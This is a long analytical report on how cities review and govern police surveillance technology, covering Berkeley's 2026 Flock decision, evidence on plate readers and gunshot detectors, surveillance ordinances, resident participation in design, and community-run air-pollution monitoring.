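In *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), the Berkeley Police Accountability Board accepted that a single platform has operational benefits, but first objected that the city would become dependent on it. If Flock had an outage or a security failure, the police would lose plate readers, cameras, video feeds and drones together. Once officers had built their work around the platform, the city would also find it hard to resist a price rise or insist on better privacy terms, because leaving would mean new equipment, retraining and rewritten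 policies.

The Board then went through the draft contract and found several clauses that the police's impact reports had not disclosed:

- Flock could keep and use anonymised data from Berkeley for its own products forever, even after the contract ended. A plate number may be gone from such data, but a pattern of times and places can still point to one driver.
- Flock could upgrade the platform as it saw fit, without the city's consent.
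- Flock's liability stopped at the previous twelve months' fees, roughly $65,000 to $80,000 for each programme.
- The city could leave early only if Flock committed a material breach and failed to fix it within 30 days, or went out of business. Flock could leave if a scandal in Berkeley threatened its reputation.

The Board's most concrete concern was the clause on upgrades, because police in nearby Mountain View had discovered that settings they hadn't chosen let outside agencies search their plate data. Berkeley's staff had looked into such incidents and blamed permissive default settings, which they said Flock had since changed.

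The Board asked for nine amendments, including a right to leave on reasonable notice and a requirement that Flock get the city's written consent before changing any feature that affects access to data. It also wanted a joint assessment of the whole system. Berkeley had reviewed plate readers, cameras, video feeds and drones separately, and none of those reviews covered what they could do together, such as spotting a car by its plate and sending a drone after it. This is a weakness in ordinances that require a separate review for each technology. The later policy on investigative software partly addresses it by requiring officers to follow the stricter policy when two apply to the same search.

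The value of a single audit trail depends on who controls it. One log is easier to check than five, but if the supplier keeps the log and can also change the settings, the city is relying on the company it is trying to supervise. A city that uses several suppliers could get some of the same benefit by requiring them all to deliver their logs in a common format.

The Board also objected to the purchasing method. Berkeley's rules call for competitive bids on service contracts above $50,000, but allow the city to join a contract that another public agency has already put out to bid. Staff were relying on such a contract, for "Weapons and Threat Detection Equipment, Services, and Other Solutions", and considered that enough competition. The Board replied that Flock had added plate readers to that contract's price list nine months after the award, so nobody had compared their price with a rival's.

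### The hearings and the council's decision

The council first took up the package on 24 March. So many people wanted to speak that the meeting ran until 1:30 in the morning and ended without a vote, as KTVU's *Berkeley delays vote on $2M Flock surveillance expansion* reported. On 7 May the council set aside three hours for comment, and the minutes record 156 speakers.

Council members could accept some parts of the package and reject others. Cecilia Lunaparra, one of Flock's opponents on the council, had filed a proposal to adopt the use policies for drones and fixed cameras, send several reports back to staff, and reject every Flock contract (City of Berkeley, 2026). Separating the rules from the purchase lets a council decide how a technology may be used before it chooses a vendor.

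The council's decision was similar but kept the existing cameras. The Berkeley City Council's *Annotated Agenda* (2026) for 7 May records two votes. By 8 to 1, members declined to proceed with the Flock package, amended the policies for drones and fixed cameras, and sent the policy for private video feeds to committee. By 5 to 4, they extended the plate-reader contract for twelve months at up to $200,000, told staff to explore a penalty of $290,000 for each violation, and ordered a competitive tender for all the components and their integration. The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026) places the tender in the 8 to 1 vote, but the official record places it in the 5 to 4 vote. Igor Tregub, who had called for competitive bidding, therefore voted against the tender, presumably because the same vote gave Flock more money.

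The members who spoke disagreed more about how to weigh possible misuse of data against crimes already happening than about the technology. Rashi Kesarwani said that letting violent offenders escape weighed on her conscience as much as a data breach would. Mayor Adena Ishii understood why the police valued the tools, but she didn't trust Flock or the federal government and doubted that legal safeguards would hold against federal authorities. A better impact report could reduce this disagreement a little by showing how often each harm occurs, but it couldn't resolve it.

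On 30 June the council adopted use policies for private video feeds and investigative software by 6 to 1, with one abstention and one member absent, according to the Berkeley City Council's *Annotated Agenda* (2026) for that date. The same evening it approved the tender on the consent calendar. The tender, the City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026), invited proposals in six areas by 20 August and allowed bidders to offer one product or several. Any large contract has to go back to the council. The expansion continued after the review, but through an open competition instead of a deal with one company, and with many of the rules already in place.

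Critics told The Berkeley Scanner that they would oppose more surveillance regardless of the vendor, so seeking bids would not address their objection (*Berkeley police hope to seek bids soon for drones, cameras*, 2026).

### Evidence of benefit

Berkeley's city code requires the council to find, before it approves a system, that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties as far as possible, and that there is "no feasible alternative with similar utility" that would affect people's rights less. To make these findings responsibly, a council needs to know what the system achieves and how often it is wrong.

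Berkeley's police said plate readers had helped in more than 161 cases and contributed to 83 arrests. The police chief said the share of robberies solved had risen from 34% to 49% since the contract began, Government Technology reported. This before-and-after comparison in a single city doesn't separate the effect of the readers from other changes. Crime was falling across much of the United States in the same years, and with fewer robberies to investigate, detectives have more time for each one and may solve a larger share without any new cameras. Isolating the readers' effect would require comparing Berkeley with similar cities that didn't install them, or comparing districts that got them at different times.

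The strongest study design is a randomised trial. Cynthia Lum and colleagues published one in 2011, conducted in two neighbouring jurisdictions in Virginia. They sent police cars with plate readers to a randomly chosen half of 30 small, high-crime areas. Crime did not fall measurably in the patrolled areas. The trial was small, with only a few equipped cars, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also tested whether patrols deter crime, while cities today mostly lease fixed cameras whose records help detectives afterwards. A council that wants plate readers for investigations should ask for evidence on cases solved, which this trial does little to provide.

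Researchers have studied gunshot detectors more thoroughly. Mitchell Doucette and colleagues (2021) compared 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant change in gun homicides or arrests in counties whose police adopted ShotSpotter, the leading system. The microphones cover only a small part of a county, so a local benefit might not have shown up in the countywide figures. Eric Piza and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem in Kansas City, Missouri, by comparing the covered area with similar places elsewhere in the city. Police recovered more ballistic evidence in the covered area, but shootings did not decline.

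Between January 2020 and May 2021, the system produced 50,176 alerts for probable gunshots, and Chicago sent officers to all of them expecting gunfire. The city's inspector general found that police records showed evidence of a gun crime for about 9% of the alerts. The other 91% were not all false alarms, since a shooter can leave before the police arrive and casings are easy to miss in the dark.

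These studies suggest that a detector can help police collect evidence without reducing shootings. A council should therefore make the department say which benefit it is promising. If the department promises fewer shootings, the research support is weak. If it promises faster help for victims or more shell casings for the laboratory, the council can weigh that against other ways to spend the money.

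Some councils have begun to ask for proof that plate readers work. Umanzor (2026) reported in *City council wants proof that license-plate readers solve crimes* that in September the council of Richmond, California, put off approving plate readers and had staff compile data on the existing ones, while police warned that the delay could leave them without working cameras by the end of the year. Berkeley instead wrote the requirement into its twelve-month extension. Staff must present an assessment of the readers' effectiveness, and of compliance with the rules, at least 30 days before the extension ends. The system keeps running while the city gathers evidence, but whoever writes the assessment will have to find something to compare Berkeley with.

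### How many alerts are correct

When the thing a system detects is rare, most of its alarms can be false even if the system is very accurate.

In a hypothetical but plausible example, a city's plate readers make 1,000,000 reads, 500 of which are of wanted vehicles. The software detects 95% of the wanted vehicles and makes a false match on 0.1% of the other reads.

| | Reads | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
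| Wanted vehicles | 500 | 475 correct |
| Other vehicles | 999,500 | about 1,000 false |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,475 |

Of the 1,475 alerts, 475 are correct, which is 32%, or about one in three. The software made a false match on only one ordinary car in a thousand, but there were so many ordinary cars that these mistakes outnumber the real finds by two to one. In general, if *p* is the share of reads that are of wanted vehicles, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-match rate, the share of correct alerts is

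*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *f* and *p*. If false matches fall to 0.01% of reads, there are about 100 of them and 83% of alerts are correct. If false matches stay at 0.1% but only 50 of the million reads are of wanted vehicles, fewer than one alert in twenty is correct. So the same camera can produce mostly correct alerts with a long list of stolen cars and mostly false ones with a short list of kidnapping suspects.

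A council should therefore be careful with any claim that a system is "99.9% accurate", because that could describe the software in this example even though most of its alerts are wrong. The useful figure is the share of alerts that are correct, measured on the city's own streets. Flock's count of inaccurate alerts includes only those that somebody reported, so a city needs to check a sample itself.

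An officer who compares the plate with the photograph before stopping the car will catch many of the false matches, and the department can report how many alerts remain after that check. This comparison won't catch a mistake in the hot list. If the owner got a stolen car back last week and nobody updated the list, the camera reads the plate correctly and the police stop the owner. A council needs to hear about these stops too, including how many ended with guns drawn.

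### Emergencies and lawsuits

Nearly every ordinance has an exigent-use clause, which lets a department use an unapproved system in an emergency and report afterwards, so that a search for a missing child, for example, doesn't have to wait for a council meeting. The danger is that the department may keep using the system after the emergency ends. The City of Berkeley's *Surveillance Technology Use and Community Safety Ordinance* (2018) has a separate section on temporary use, and the police must produce an acquisition report if they want to keep the technology permanently. The council then has to make the same finding on benefits and costs as for any other purchase.

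Somebody has to be able to enforce the procedure if a department ignores it. Oakland lets people sue the city if it has used surveillance technology on them in breach of its surveillance ordinance. Those who win get at least $1,000 in damages, and the city pays their lawyers' fees. Without that minimum few people would bother to sue, since it is hard to put a dollar value on the harm of having your car photographed. Cities worry about the expense, which falls on taxpayers rather than the officer who broke the rule. Residents also can't sue over a violation they never hear about, so the Oakland City Council's *Surveillance and Community Safety Ordinance* (2018) calls for reporting that lets the public verify whether the city has kept to its safeguards.

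Lawsuits of this kind target the city, although the company may be at fault. Berkeley's ordinance requires its use policies to contain enforceable sanctions for intentional violations, but the Board pointed out that the police had written sanctions only for their own staff, not for Flock. In May the council asked staff to draft an amendment that would let the city penalise or drop a supplier for a violation.

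### What Austin's proposal adds

The City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), a resolution that went before the Austin, Texas, council in February 2026, addresses several of the problems Berkeley ran into. It directs the city manager to draft an ordinance and specifies what the ordinance must contain.

Austin's ordinance would require the city to write the relevant parts of the use policy into the supplier's contract and to show council members the proposed contract at least two weeks before they voted. Berkeley's Board learned of Flock's rights over anonymised data from a contract that arrived the day before its meeting. A clause granting such rights would be unlawful in Austin, because the ordinance would forbid a vendor to collect data for marketing, product development or any other interest of its own.

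Austin would also require each use policy to describe a system's AI and machine-learning features and state whether such tools will use the city's data. Berkeley's twelve elements, from 2018, include nothing on AI, and its council committee had to raise the matter itself. But a description would not show how often the software errs, and the resolution's list of policy contents does not require error rates or independent testing.

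The city manager's office would write a privacy assessment of every proposed system, using ten warning signs. These include collecting data on people who aren't suspected of anything (the resolution's example is plate readers), giving outsiders access to the data, and frequent violations involving the same technology in other cities. If the assessment finds little or no risk, the department can go ahead without a council vote. This saves the council from debating harmless equipment, but it also lets city staff decide which systems the council votes on.

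The resolution is stricter about what counts as an emergency than about how quickly the department must report one. General crime reduction, traffic safety and routine police work do not count. The department must stop using the system when the emergency ends and may keep only data related to the emergency. But it has 120 days to tell the council, and longer if the city manager certifies that disclosure would endanger an active investigation. That is a long time for the public not to know about a new system, even if most emergencies will be over within days.

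### Why some cities never pass such a law

This process depends on the city having an ordinance. *Four Obstacles to Local Surveillance Ordinances* (Fidler and Liu, 2020) looks at five cities where proposed ordinances had stalled: St. Louis, Missouri; Northampton, Massachusetts; Ann Arbor, Michigan; Hartford, Connecticut; and Miami Beach, Florida.

One obstacle was mayors with veto power, who objected in three of the five cities. In St. Louis, the mayor's office surprised the bill's sponsors by issuing its own executive order, arguing that accountability for surveillance should rest with the mayor. The office was also slow to give the council information, which delayed the bill by at least six months. Northampton's mayor vetoed an ordinance, saying it wasn't comprehensive enough, but Fidler and Liu couldn't tell whether that objection was sincere.

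In four cities the police opposed the proposal from the beginning, and it never reached the mayor. Police in Miami Beach objected that the reports would take "thousands of man hours". San Francisco's experience shows that the paperwork does take time, since one employee there administers the whole ordinance. Police in Hartford and Ann Arbor feared that the rules would make it harder to fight crime, which could happen if a review delays a useful tool. Berkeley's police made a related argument in 2026, saying that they were short of officers and needed technology to do the work. New York's police had gone further and opposed even a reporting law, arguing that published details would help criminals avoid detection. Ordinances can partly meet that objection by keeping precise locations and details of current investigations out of the published reports.

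The objection that review costs too much is weaker for a powerful system than for a trivial one, since a few weeks of staff time is a fairly small expense for reviewing a $2 million platform that records every passing car.

Fidler and Liu also found that debates went badly when they turned into arguments about cameras. Many residents like cameras, and about a dozen came to a hearing in Hartford to oppose the ordinance and ask for more of them. A St. Louis alderwoman opposed that city's proposal because she mistakenly believed it would ban cameras. Finally, proposals faced the familiar complaints that the council was overreaching and endangering the public.

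Five cities are too few to show which obstacle matters most, and Fidler and Liu did not check how often the police had supported the ordinances that passed in fourteen other places. Some cities have passed ordinances despite these obstacles. The mayor of Lawrence, Massachusetts, vetoed the council's ordinance in 2018, saying that the council was "creating solutions to a problem that does not exist", but the council overrode the veto.

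## Giving residents a part in design and approval

Residents spoke at Berkeley's May hearing on the Flock package after the police and the company had settled what it contained. Participatory design involves the people affected by a system earlier, so that they help set its aims, form and limits.

Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces as a way to give workers power over the technology they had to use. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, one early project, UTOPIA, produced a legal agreement backed by a trade union's authority. Later projects kept the workshops but seldom had a union's backing. The same work cites a survey of more than 80 papers on participation in AI, which found that most projects gathered information from people but left the decisions to others.

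### Who takes part, when and with what effect

An open invitation tends to attract people who already deal with the city government. In interviews for *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023), Amsterdam officials called these people the "usual suspects" and said that low literacy made it harder for others in one district to contribute. The city sometimes pays people to take part, and it also holds events at local festivals and community centres so that residents don't have to go to the city government.

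A doctoral project in Montréal, described in *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), recruited through organisations instead. It contacted 100, including neighbourhood councils, disability groups and faith groups. Thirty took part, and the project paid participants for their time. Organisations can reach people who would never answer a notice from the city, but whoever draws up the list decides which groups are invited. Rules from the city government of Amsterdam (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) divide that power for one municipal advisory council. The city executive and the council's sitting members each fill half the seats on the committee that nominates new members, but the executive still makes the appointment.

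What residents can change depends on when they are consulted. Before a department has chosen a product, they can ask whether it needs one, but they have no contract or error rate to examine. By the time of a hearing they may have both, but staff have often already spent months on the purchase. In Amsterdam, most participation took place within individual projects and had no effect on the policy decisions behind them.

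Participants also need information they can understand, and officials may struggle to understand it themselves. An Amsterdam model scored 0.8 on "intersection over union", which measures how closely the area marked by the software overlaps with the real object. Staff mistakenly described this as 80% accuracy. Residents wrongly believed that the city's parking-enforcement cars recorded the likenesses of people in the street.

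Whoever sets up a participation process must also decide whether its result is binding. Oakland's council must at least consider its advisory commission's recommendation before approving a surveillance technology, which gives the commission more force than most participation projects have.

### Questions for a public hearing

Researchers in Seattle found that city staff did not recognise the algorithms in their own surveillance equipment, and then set out to help people outside government find these algorithms. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers' partners changed the plan.

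The first design of the kit, in January 2019, was meant to help policymakers identify algorithmic systems and give them a checklist of red flags. The researchers expected to consult community panels near the end, but the partner organisations asked to be involved throughout. In June a civil rights organisation persuaded the team to write for community organisers and activists. Small groups from other organisations explained how they worked, which led the team to aim the kit at the public comment period on new technologies. In July participants asked for less technical language, so the team replaced some machine-learning concepts with questions about use, such as whether operators learn how accurate the system is. After three panels in August with people from communities that surveillance had harmed, the team shortened the kit and focused it more on harm.

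The finished version had three parts. One is a flowchart that helps people work out whether a device contains an algorithm and what the algorithm does. An organiser can use it to distinguish a licence plate reader from an ordinary camera and to ask how the software might fail. Some plate readers, for example, cannot tell which state issued a plate, so the software could mistake a driver from Arizona for one from Pennsylvania with a similar plate number.

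The second part is a questionnaire to use with officials. It covers technical failures like that one and harm from systems that work correctly. If police use an accurate reader to look for cars with unpaid parking tickets, they will still stop more poor drivers, and poverty in the United States is closely tied to race. The third part is an online demonstration of facial recognition, which compares ten photographs of celebrities with a database of 60 and shows the eight closest matches for each.

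The participants changed the toolkit's audience, its language and when it would be used. Katell and colleagues describe how they built it but do not report whether it changed a hearing or a purchase. They found that data scientists wanted exact terms that organisers found overwhelming. They also worried that the demonstration might suggest facial recognition would be fine if it were accurate, so they added case studies and quotations from people who objected to accurate systems too. They note that any group can use a checklist for its own ends, as wealthy residents have done with environmental review to block housing.

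### Disputing a system already in use

Drivers in Amsterdam have a fairly good way to appeal a parking fine, but an ordinary appeal like this gives residents no way to dispute the enforcement system itself. The city's enforcement cars scan parked cars, and software reads their plates and looks them up in a national register. If the driver hasn't paid within five minutes of the scan, an inspector checks four photographs for a good reason for not paying, such as unloading, and sends a colleague on a scooter if in doubt. A driver who gets a fine has six weeks to appeal, on a website that shows the photographs.

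Alfrink and colleagues explored what such a procedure could look like through speculative design, in which designers depict something that doesn't exist yet so that people can argue about it. They made a two-minute video about a camera car that finds rubbish in the street. In the video, people feel watched and avoid public places, the software mistakes other objects for rubbish, and a model trained on old data sends lorries to the wrong streets. Residents get an explanation, contact the city, talk to an official and receive a decision. The city then changes the system, for instance by having a person check the images before a crew goes out.

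The researchers showed the video to 17 of the city's civil servants between May and September 2022. Most liked the idea that government should answer residents better, but the researchers identified thirteen obstacles from the interviews.

One was "reporting inequality", in which affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often and get better service as a result. The city had tried detecting rubbish by camera partly for this reason. If it adjusted the software whenever somebody complained, the same neighbourhoods could regain their advantage. Some officials answered that a complaint can still justify a change that benefits most residents. That seems right, but somebody in the city would have to weigh each complaint, and officials already lacked the time.

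Contracts were another obstacle. Amsterdam's tenders typically last three years, and officials said the city could not add new requirements for a supplier until the next one. A resident could therefore persuade the city that a system should change and still wait years for the change. The city can more easily correct software it develops itself.

Several officials thought that the elected municipal council should decide whether to use an algorithm at all, because system developers do not answer to voters. One said that direct participation is most useful in individual projects, where people discuss how a system should work. This is a reasonable division of labour, provided that the council actually debates whether to use the algorithm. All the study's participants were officials, ten of them from the innovation department, so it is better evidence of the city's difficulties than of whether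 residents would consider the process fair.

### Setting conditions before police choose a tool

A one-day workshop in Britain brought together 15 people from the police, 11 community representatives and 4 academics at the stage when a force is still considering whether to use AI. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes how they considered 13 uses of AI in mixed groups, with particular attention to racial bias. An information sheet for each use gave a real example, its purpose and its known risks.

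Each group filled in a worksheet, rating the use green (deploy with minimal checks), amber (deploy only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy). They also gave their reasons and listed the checks they wanted before and after deployment. The table shows how many groups gave each rating for five of the uses.

| Use of AI | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
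| Mapping likely crime hotspots | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Jorgensen and colleagues count the last three as rejected because their average rating was worse than amber. Only predicting reoffending got a red from every group that rated it, and participants objected to the very idea of it. Such tools learn from arrests and convictions, which partly reflect whom the police choose to stop. Participants suggested asking instead what would help a person avoid reoffending, such as housing or work.

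They were more open to mapping crime hotspots, since they thought it sensible for police to plan where to send officers. But they objected to relying on arrest data and to treating more arrests as a success.

Most groups accepted live facial recognition, which compares faces in the street with a watchlist, on strict terms. They wanted police to use it only for serious crimes, not minor ones such as cannabis use. They also asked for openness about who was on the list and what came of the alerts, and for checks on racial bias in the software, the watchlist and the choice of location. In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused its use of the technology when a study it had commissioned found that the system performed significantly differently for Black people.

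Participants attached conditions to all 13 uses, including the ones they rated green. Jorgensen and colleagues therefore say that a police force or vendor would be misusing the study if it cited the ratings as support for adopting a technology. Participants came mainly through the networks of the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme on racial disparities in policing, so they were willing to work with the police, and people who think that engagement itself is a mistake were absent. The ratings also reflect a country where most officers don't carry guns, and a false match may be far more dangerous in an American city.

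The community representatives at the workshop hesitated to speak at first because they felt they lacked technical knowledge. Many of the police knew about as little but needed less encouragement. Organisers who want equal discussion may therefore have to do more than invite equal numbers. At this workshop, the organisers moved people into new groups halfway through the day.

### Tuning a planning tool in Montréal

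The Montréal project studied how residents could shape software that rates or draws public space. In one of Mushkani's studies, 12 people scored photographs of 20 streets for accessibility, practicality, appearance and inclusivity, first alone and then in groups. Participants agreed more after discussion, but they still agreed less about inclusivity than about appearance. A model trained on residents' ratings predicted scores for about 45,000 street images. Mushkani warns against using the results to justify enforcement or surveillance.

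The larger study created a dataset called LIVS (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces) for tuning a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. Planners can use these pictures to show what a street might become. Over two years, workshops with the 30 organisations produced 634 ideas about inclusive public space, which researchers and participants reduced to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Participants wrote 440 descriptions of places, and a language model added 2,910 more. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, turned the descriptions into pictures.

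Eighteen people then compared the pictures in pairs. For each pair they saw three of the six criteria and moved a slider towards the better picture, or left it in the middle if neither was better. This gave 37,710 usable comparisons, and the project used 35,510 of them for tuning.

The tuning method, direct preference optimisation, makes a model more likely to produce the preferred picture in each pair and less likely to produce the other. It needs a single winner, so the project went by the majority of the three criteria. A picture of a square with comfortable benches but no ramp could win on comfort and invitingness, lose on accessibility, and still count as the better picture. Neutral comparisons counted for neither picture.

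In a later workshop, residents made 2,100 judgments between pictures from the tuned model and pictures from the original.

| Judgment | Number | Share of all judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model better | 700 | 33% |
| Original model better | 300 | 14% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52% |

The tuned model wins in a third of all judgments, and in just over half, residents saw no overall improvement or had no preference. Leaving out these neutral answers raises its win rate to 70%, so a city that published only that figure would be claiming much more agreement than it had found.

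Neutral answers can have several causes, and each calls for a different response. Some qualities are hard to see in a picture, as participants said of inclusivity in particular, and the city should not use the pictures as evidence of them. Sometimes the description was too vague to produce two really different places. Better descriptions would help, since those written by participants led to fewer neutral answers than those from the language model. In other cases, both pictures showed acceptable compromises, or one was better for some people and worse for others. More training cannot settle these cases, and Mushkani argues that the city should discuss them openly.

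Poor pictures explain only some of the neutral answers. These answers were more common when two pictures looked alike or had visible flaws, but for inclusivity and diversity they remained common even when the pictures were clear and different.

The tuned model's pictures often had clearer paths and better seating, but they did not reliably include ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs. Most people tended to prefer its pictures, but two who had joined after the workshops on the criteria showed no clear preference. The model may have learned the taste of those who helped define the criteria, though two people are too few to prove this.

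This work tuned a planning tool. In the workshop scenarios in *LIVS* (2025), the paper on the dataset, groups picture places such as a suburban park with seating or a downtown plaza. Residents had real influence over how the tool drew such places, but they did not decide whether to put a camera or sensor there.

### How participation can absorb opposition

Some critics think participation can even help a government carry on as before, because officials can truthfully say they consulted the public.

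An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it usually chooses the categories before anyone speaks. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* calls this the "legibility trap". A count of meetings or a list of concerns about data security fits easily into the record, but a demand not to build the system at all often has no place in it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials described six meetings about a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment, in a document that did not record what people said there. The families whose data the tool used do not appear as participants in any of the records the paper examined.

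Detroit is the paper's main example of a full public process that changed nothing. The police signed a contract for facial recognition with the company DataWorks Plus in 2017, without public input or a council vote. The council voted to extend the contract in September 2020, after a coalition of civil rights groups had opposed it through several hearings. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate, explaining his vote, said that victims of crime wanted every available tool. According to the paper, his response turned a charge of racial injustice into one preference among others, which other preferences could then outweigh.

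Detroit's ordinance followed in 2021, but its exigent-use clause lets the police continue or expand surveillance in an emergency without the council vote the law otherwise requires. The police decide what counts as an emergency, and the approval process moves to a closed session. Petty predicted that repeated extensions would undermine the law.

The clause is stronger evidence for the objection than the hearing is, because the clause lets the police decide when the main safeguard applies, whatever anyone intended. At the hearing, Tate may have understood Petty and disagreed, and people can be heard and still lose a vote. The paper relies on 22 documents from three places, and these cannot show what council members were thinking.

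Southerland takes up a more radical version of the objection in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*. Abolitionists want to replace policing and prisons with investment in people's health, safety and welfare. Many of them share the Stop LAPD Spying group's view that oversight laws entrench surveillance, and add that a completed review gives the police a ready answer to complaints. Southerland accepts much of this and finds "scant evidence" that these laws have been central to stopping police technologies, apart from bans on particular technologies.

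Public anger has sometimes worked faster. New York's police acquired a robot dog in August 2020 and used it about half a dozen times before an outcry forced them to withdraw it. Southerland doubts they would have withdrawn it without that summer's nationwide protests against police violence, so a city can hardly rely on public anger for oversight.

### The case for taking part anyway

Southerland still thinks that opponents of surveillance should use the laws, because the laws force police to disclose what surveillance technology they have and advocates can use each gain as a "ratchet" towards stronger limits. Southerland proposes amending the laws and giving a larger role to institutions whose interests match those of the people under surveillance. Berkeley's refusal of the Flock package in 2026 gives this view some support, although the city later sought bids for similar technology.

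Jorgensen and colleagues defend participation for what it can reveal. Workshop participants objected most firmly to predicting reoffending, which Britain has done for decades. Technical reviewers might have expected stronger resistance to hotspot mapping and facial recognition, since researchers have documented bias in both. The objection showed that participants opposed the purpose and not just the software. The worksheet's "do not deploy" box also suggests a partial answer to the legibility trap, which is to design records that let participants reject a system.

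But a box does not oblige anyone to act on it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* finds that Oakland partly avoided this problem because its law gave the council the power to refuse before any particular proposal existed, made the reviewing commission independent of the police, required the city to show that the benefits outweighed the costs, and required the police to report every year. The commission's nine volunteers still had no full-time staff to collect information, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had failed to provide documents the commission requested. The paper recommends paying for independent review and publishing residents' demands not to deploy a system.

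Giving participants a veto also raises a democratic objection. Amsterdam officials pointed out that people in a workshop represent only themselves and are not legally accountable for what they decide. The officials thought that more influence should come with more obligations. An elected council avoids this problem, but Detroit's elected council extended the contract. Cities can reduce both problems by having the council adopt limits in advance and letting an independent body of residents enforce them. The authority then comes from an election but does not depend on how the council votes at one hearing.

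### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, though not used in public space, is a test of whether consultation can stop a system. The city's standing citizens' council on work and income, the Participatieraad, advised on the model.

The model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information about a welfare applicant to predict whether the application needed investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer applications, find a real problem in more of those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

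In 2022 interviews, officials told Alfrink and colleagues that a work participation council had recently advised against using AI to evaluate benefit applications. The description fits the Participatieraad and Smart Check, although the study names neither. At least one official who had worked on the proposal felt that the council hadn't fully understood it. In February 2023 the plan also shocked Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally for nearly two years, as Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025) report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*.

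The city went ahead with a live pilot from June to August 2023. It explained in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at picking out applications to investigate. The first claim had a basis, because an early version had wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and the city had largely removed that gap by reweighting cases in the training data.

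The pilot showed new disparities in wrongful flags. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find a problem hardly changed. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the pilot.

The city stopped the model because of its own measurements, not the council's negative advice, though the council may have influenced how carefully staff tested it. In July 2024, eight months after the city gave up, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* credited the Participatieraad with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". That may well be true, but such wording can also make the council's opposition look like help with the project.

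## Gathering evidence independently of the operator

Amsterdam shelved its welfare model because of figures the city had collected itself. When an operator doesn't measure what its system does, or keeps the results private, residents have to find evidence another way. People living near factories have done this by running their own pollution monitors, a practice called community air sensing. Some of their methods also work for cameras.

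### A coke works near Pittsburgh

About 70,000 people near Pittsburgh lived with pollution from the Shenango coke works, which turned coal into fuel for steelmaking and sometimes leaked smoke. Residents formed a group called Allegheny County Clean Air Now, complained to the county health department and petitioned regulators. *Community-Empowered Air Quality Monitoring System* (Hsu, Dille and colleagues, 2018) reports that the group lacked proof. Residents could seldom give the exact time of a leak or show what it had done to the air.

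In January 2015 the researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, set up a camera at a volunteer's home. It took a picture of the plant every five seconds, about 17,000 a day. Residents could search the footage online and later make short animations of leaks. The pictures showed where smoke came from but not whether it reached anyone, so the researchers added particle readings from the health department's station and a form on which residents rated smells from 1 to 5.

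The official station reported only once an hour, so a short leak could go unnoticed. The team therefore installed six commercial sensors that reported every minute, and added wind data. Volunteers provided the sites and internet connections, so coverage depended on where people offered to host a sensor. A resident who smelled sulphur could check whether the plant had just released smoke, whether the wind was blowing from it and whether a nearby sensor's readings had jumped.

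Searching the footage by hand took too long, so the researchers also built software that counted smoke pixels in each daytime frame and made animations automatically. Over about a year, people viewed 6,745 of the software's animations a total of 11,043 times, and 135 animations made by residents 477 times. The residents' animations therefore averaged about twice as many views as the software's. People mostly viewed the residents' animations within a day of a leak and the software's a week or more afterwards, which suggests that they used the software's output as an archive.

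In November 2015 the group met officials from the health department and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in a local church. Residents projected hundreds of the software's animations on a large screen and described living near the plant. The acting head of the EPA's regional air division called what the video showed "totally unacceptable". The agency agreed to keep reviewing whether the plant was complying with a 2012 consent decree, a court-approved settlement. In December the parent company announced that it would close the plant, and it did so in January 2016.

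The evidence almost certainly changed the meeting, because officials had to respond in public to pictures they could not dispute. It is much less clear whether the evidence led to the plant's closure. Several residents believed it did, and one called the images a "tipping point". But the settlement was already three years old, the campaign was older still, and a company also considers what it can earn from coke. The EPA had promised only to continue a review, and a month is very little time for a regulator to force a closure.

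Hsu and colleagues also surveyed the group and got 18 usable responses, mostly from people with postgraduate degrees. Respondents felt more confident that the group could reach its goal, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but were not significantly more aware of the pollution, which they had smelled for years. They rated their earlier and later attitudes in the same survey, and at least some did so after hearing that the plant would close, so this success may have biased their memories.

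Other projects have covered larger areas. In Imperial County, California, researchers worked with residents on a network that reported particle levels in real time. It helped find pollution hotspots and provided information about vulnerable groups, according to *CleanAirNowKC* (2021). *Smell Pittsburgh* (2019) describes a system for collecting smell reports from a whole city. Residents could already report smells to the health department by phone or online, but these reports had received little attention as a way to monitor pollution. The project made the reports public and combined 21 months of them with readings from nearby monitoring stations. A person's sense of smell can't be calibrated, but if many people report the same smell on a day when a station records a rise in pollution, each source supports the other.

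### How calibration makes a reading credible

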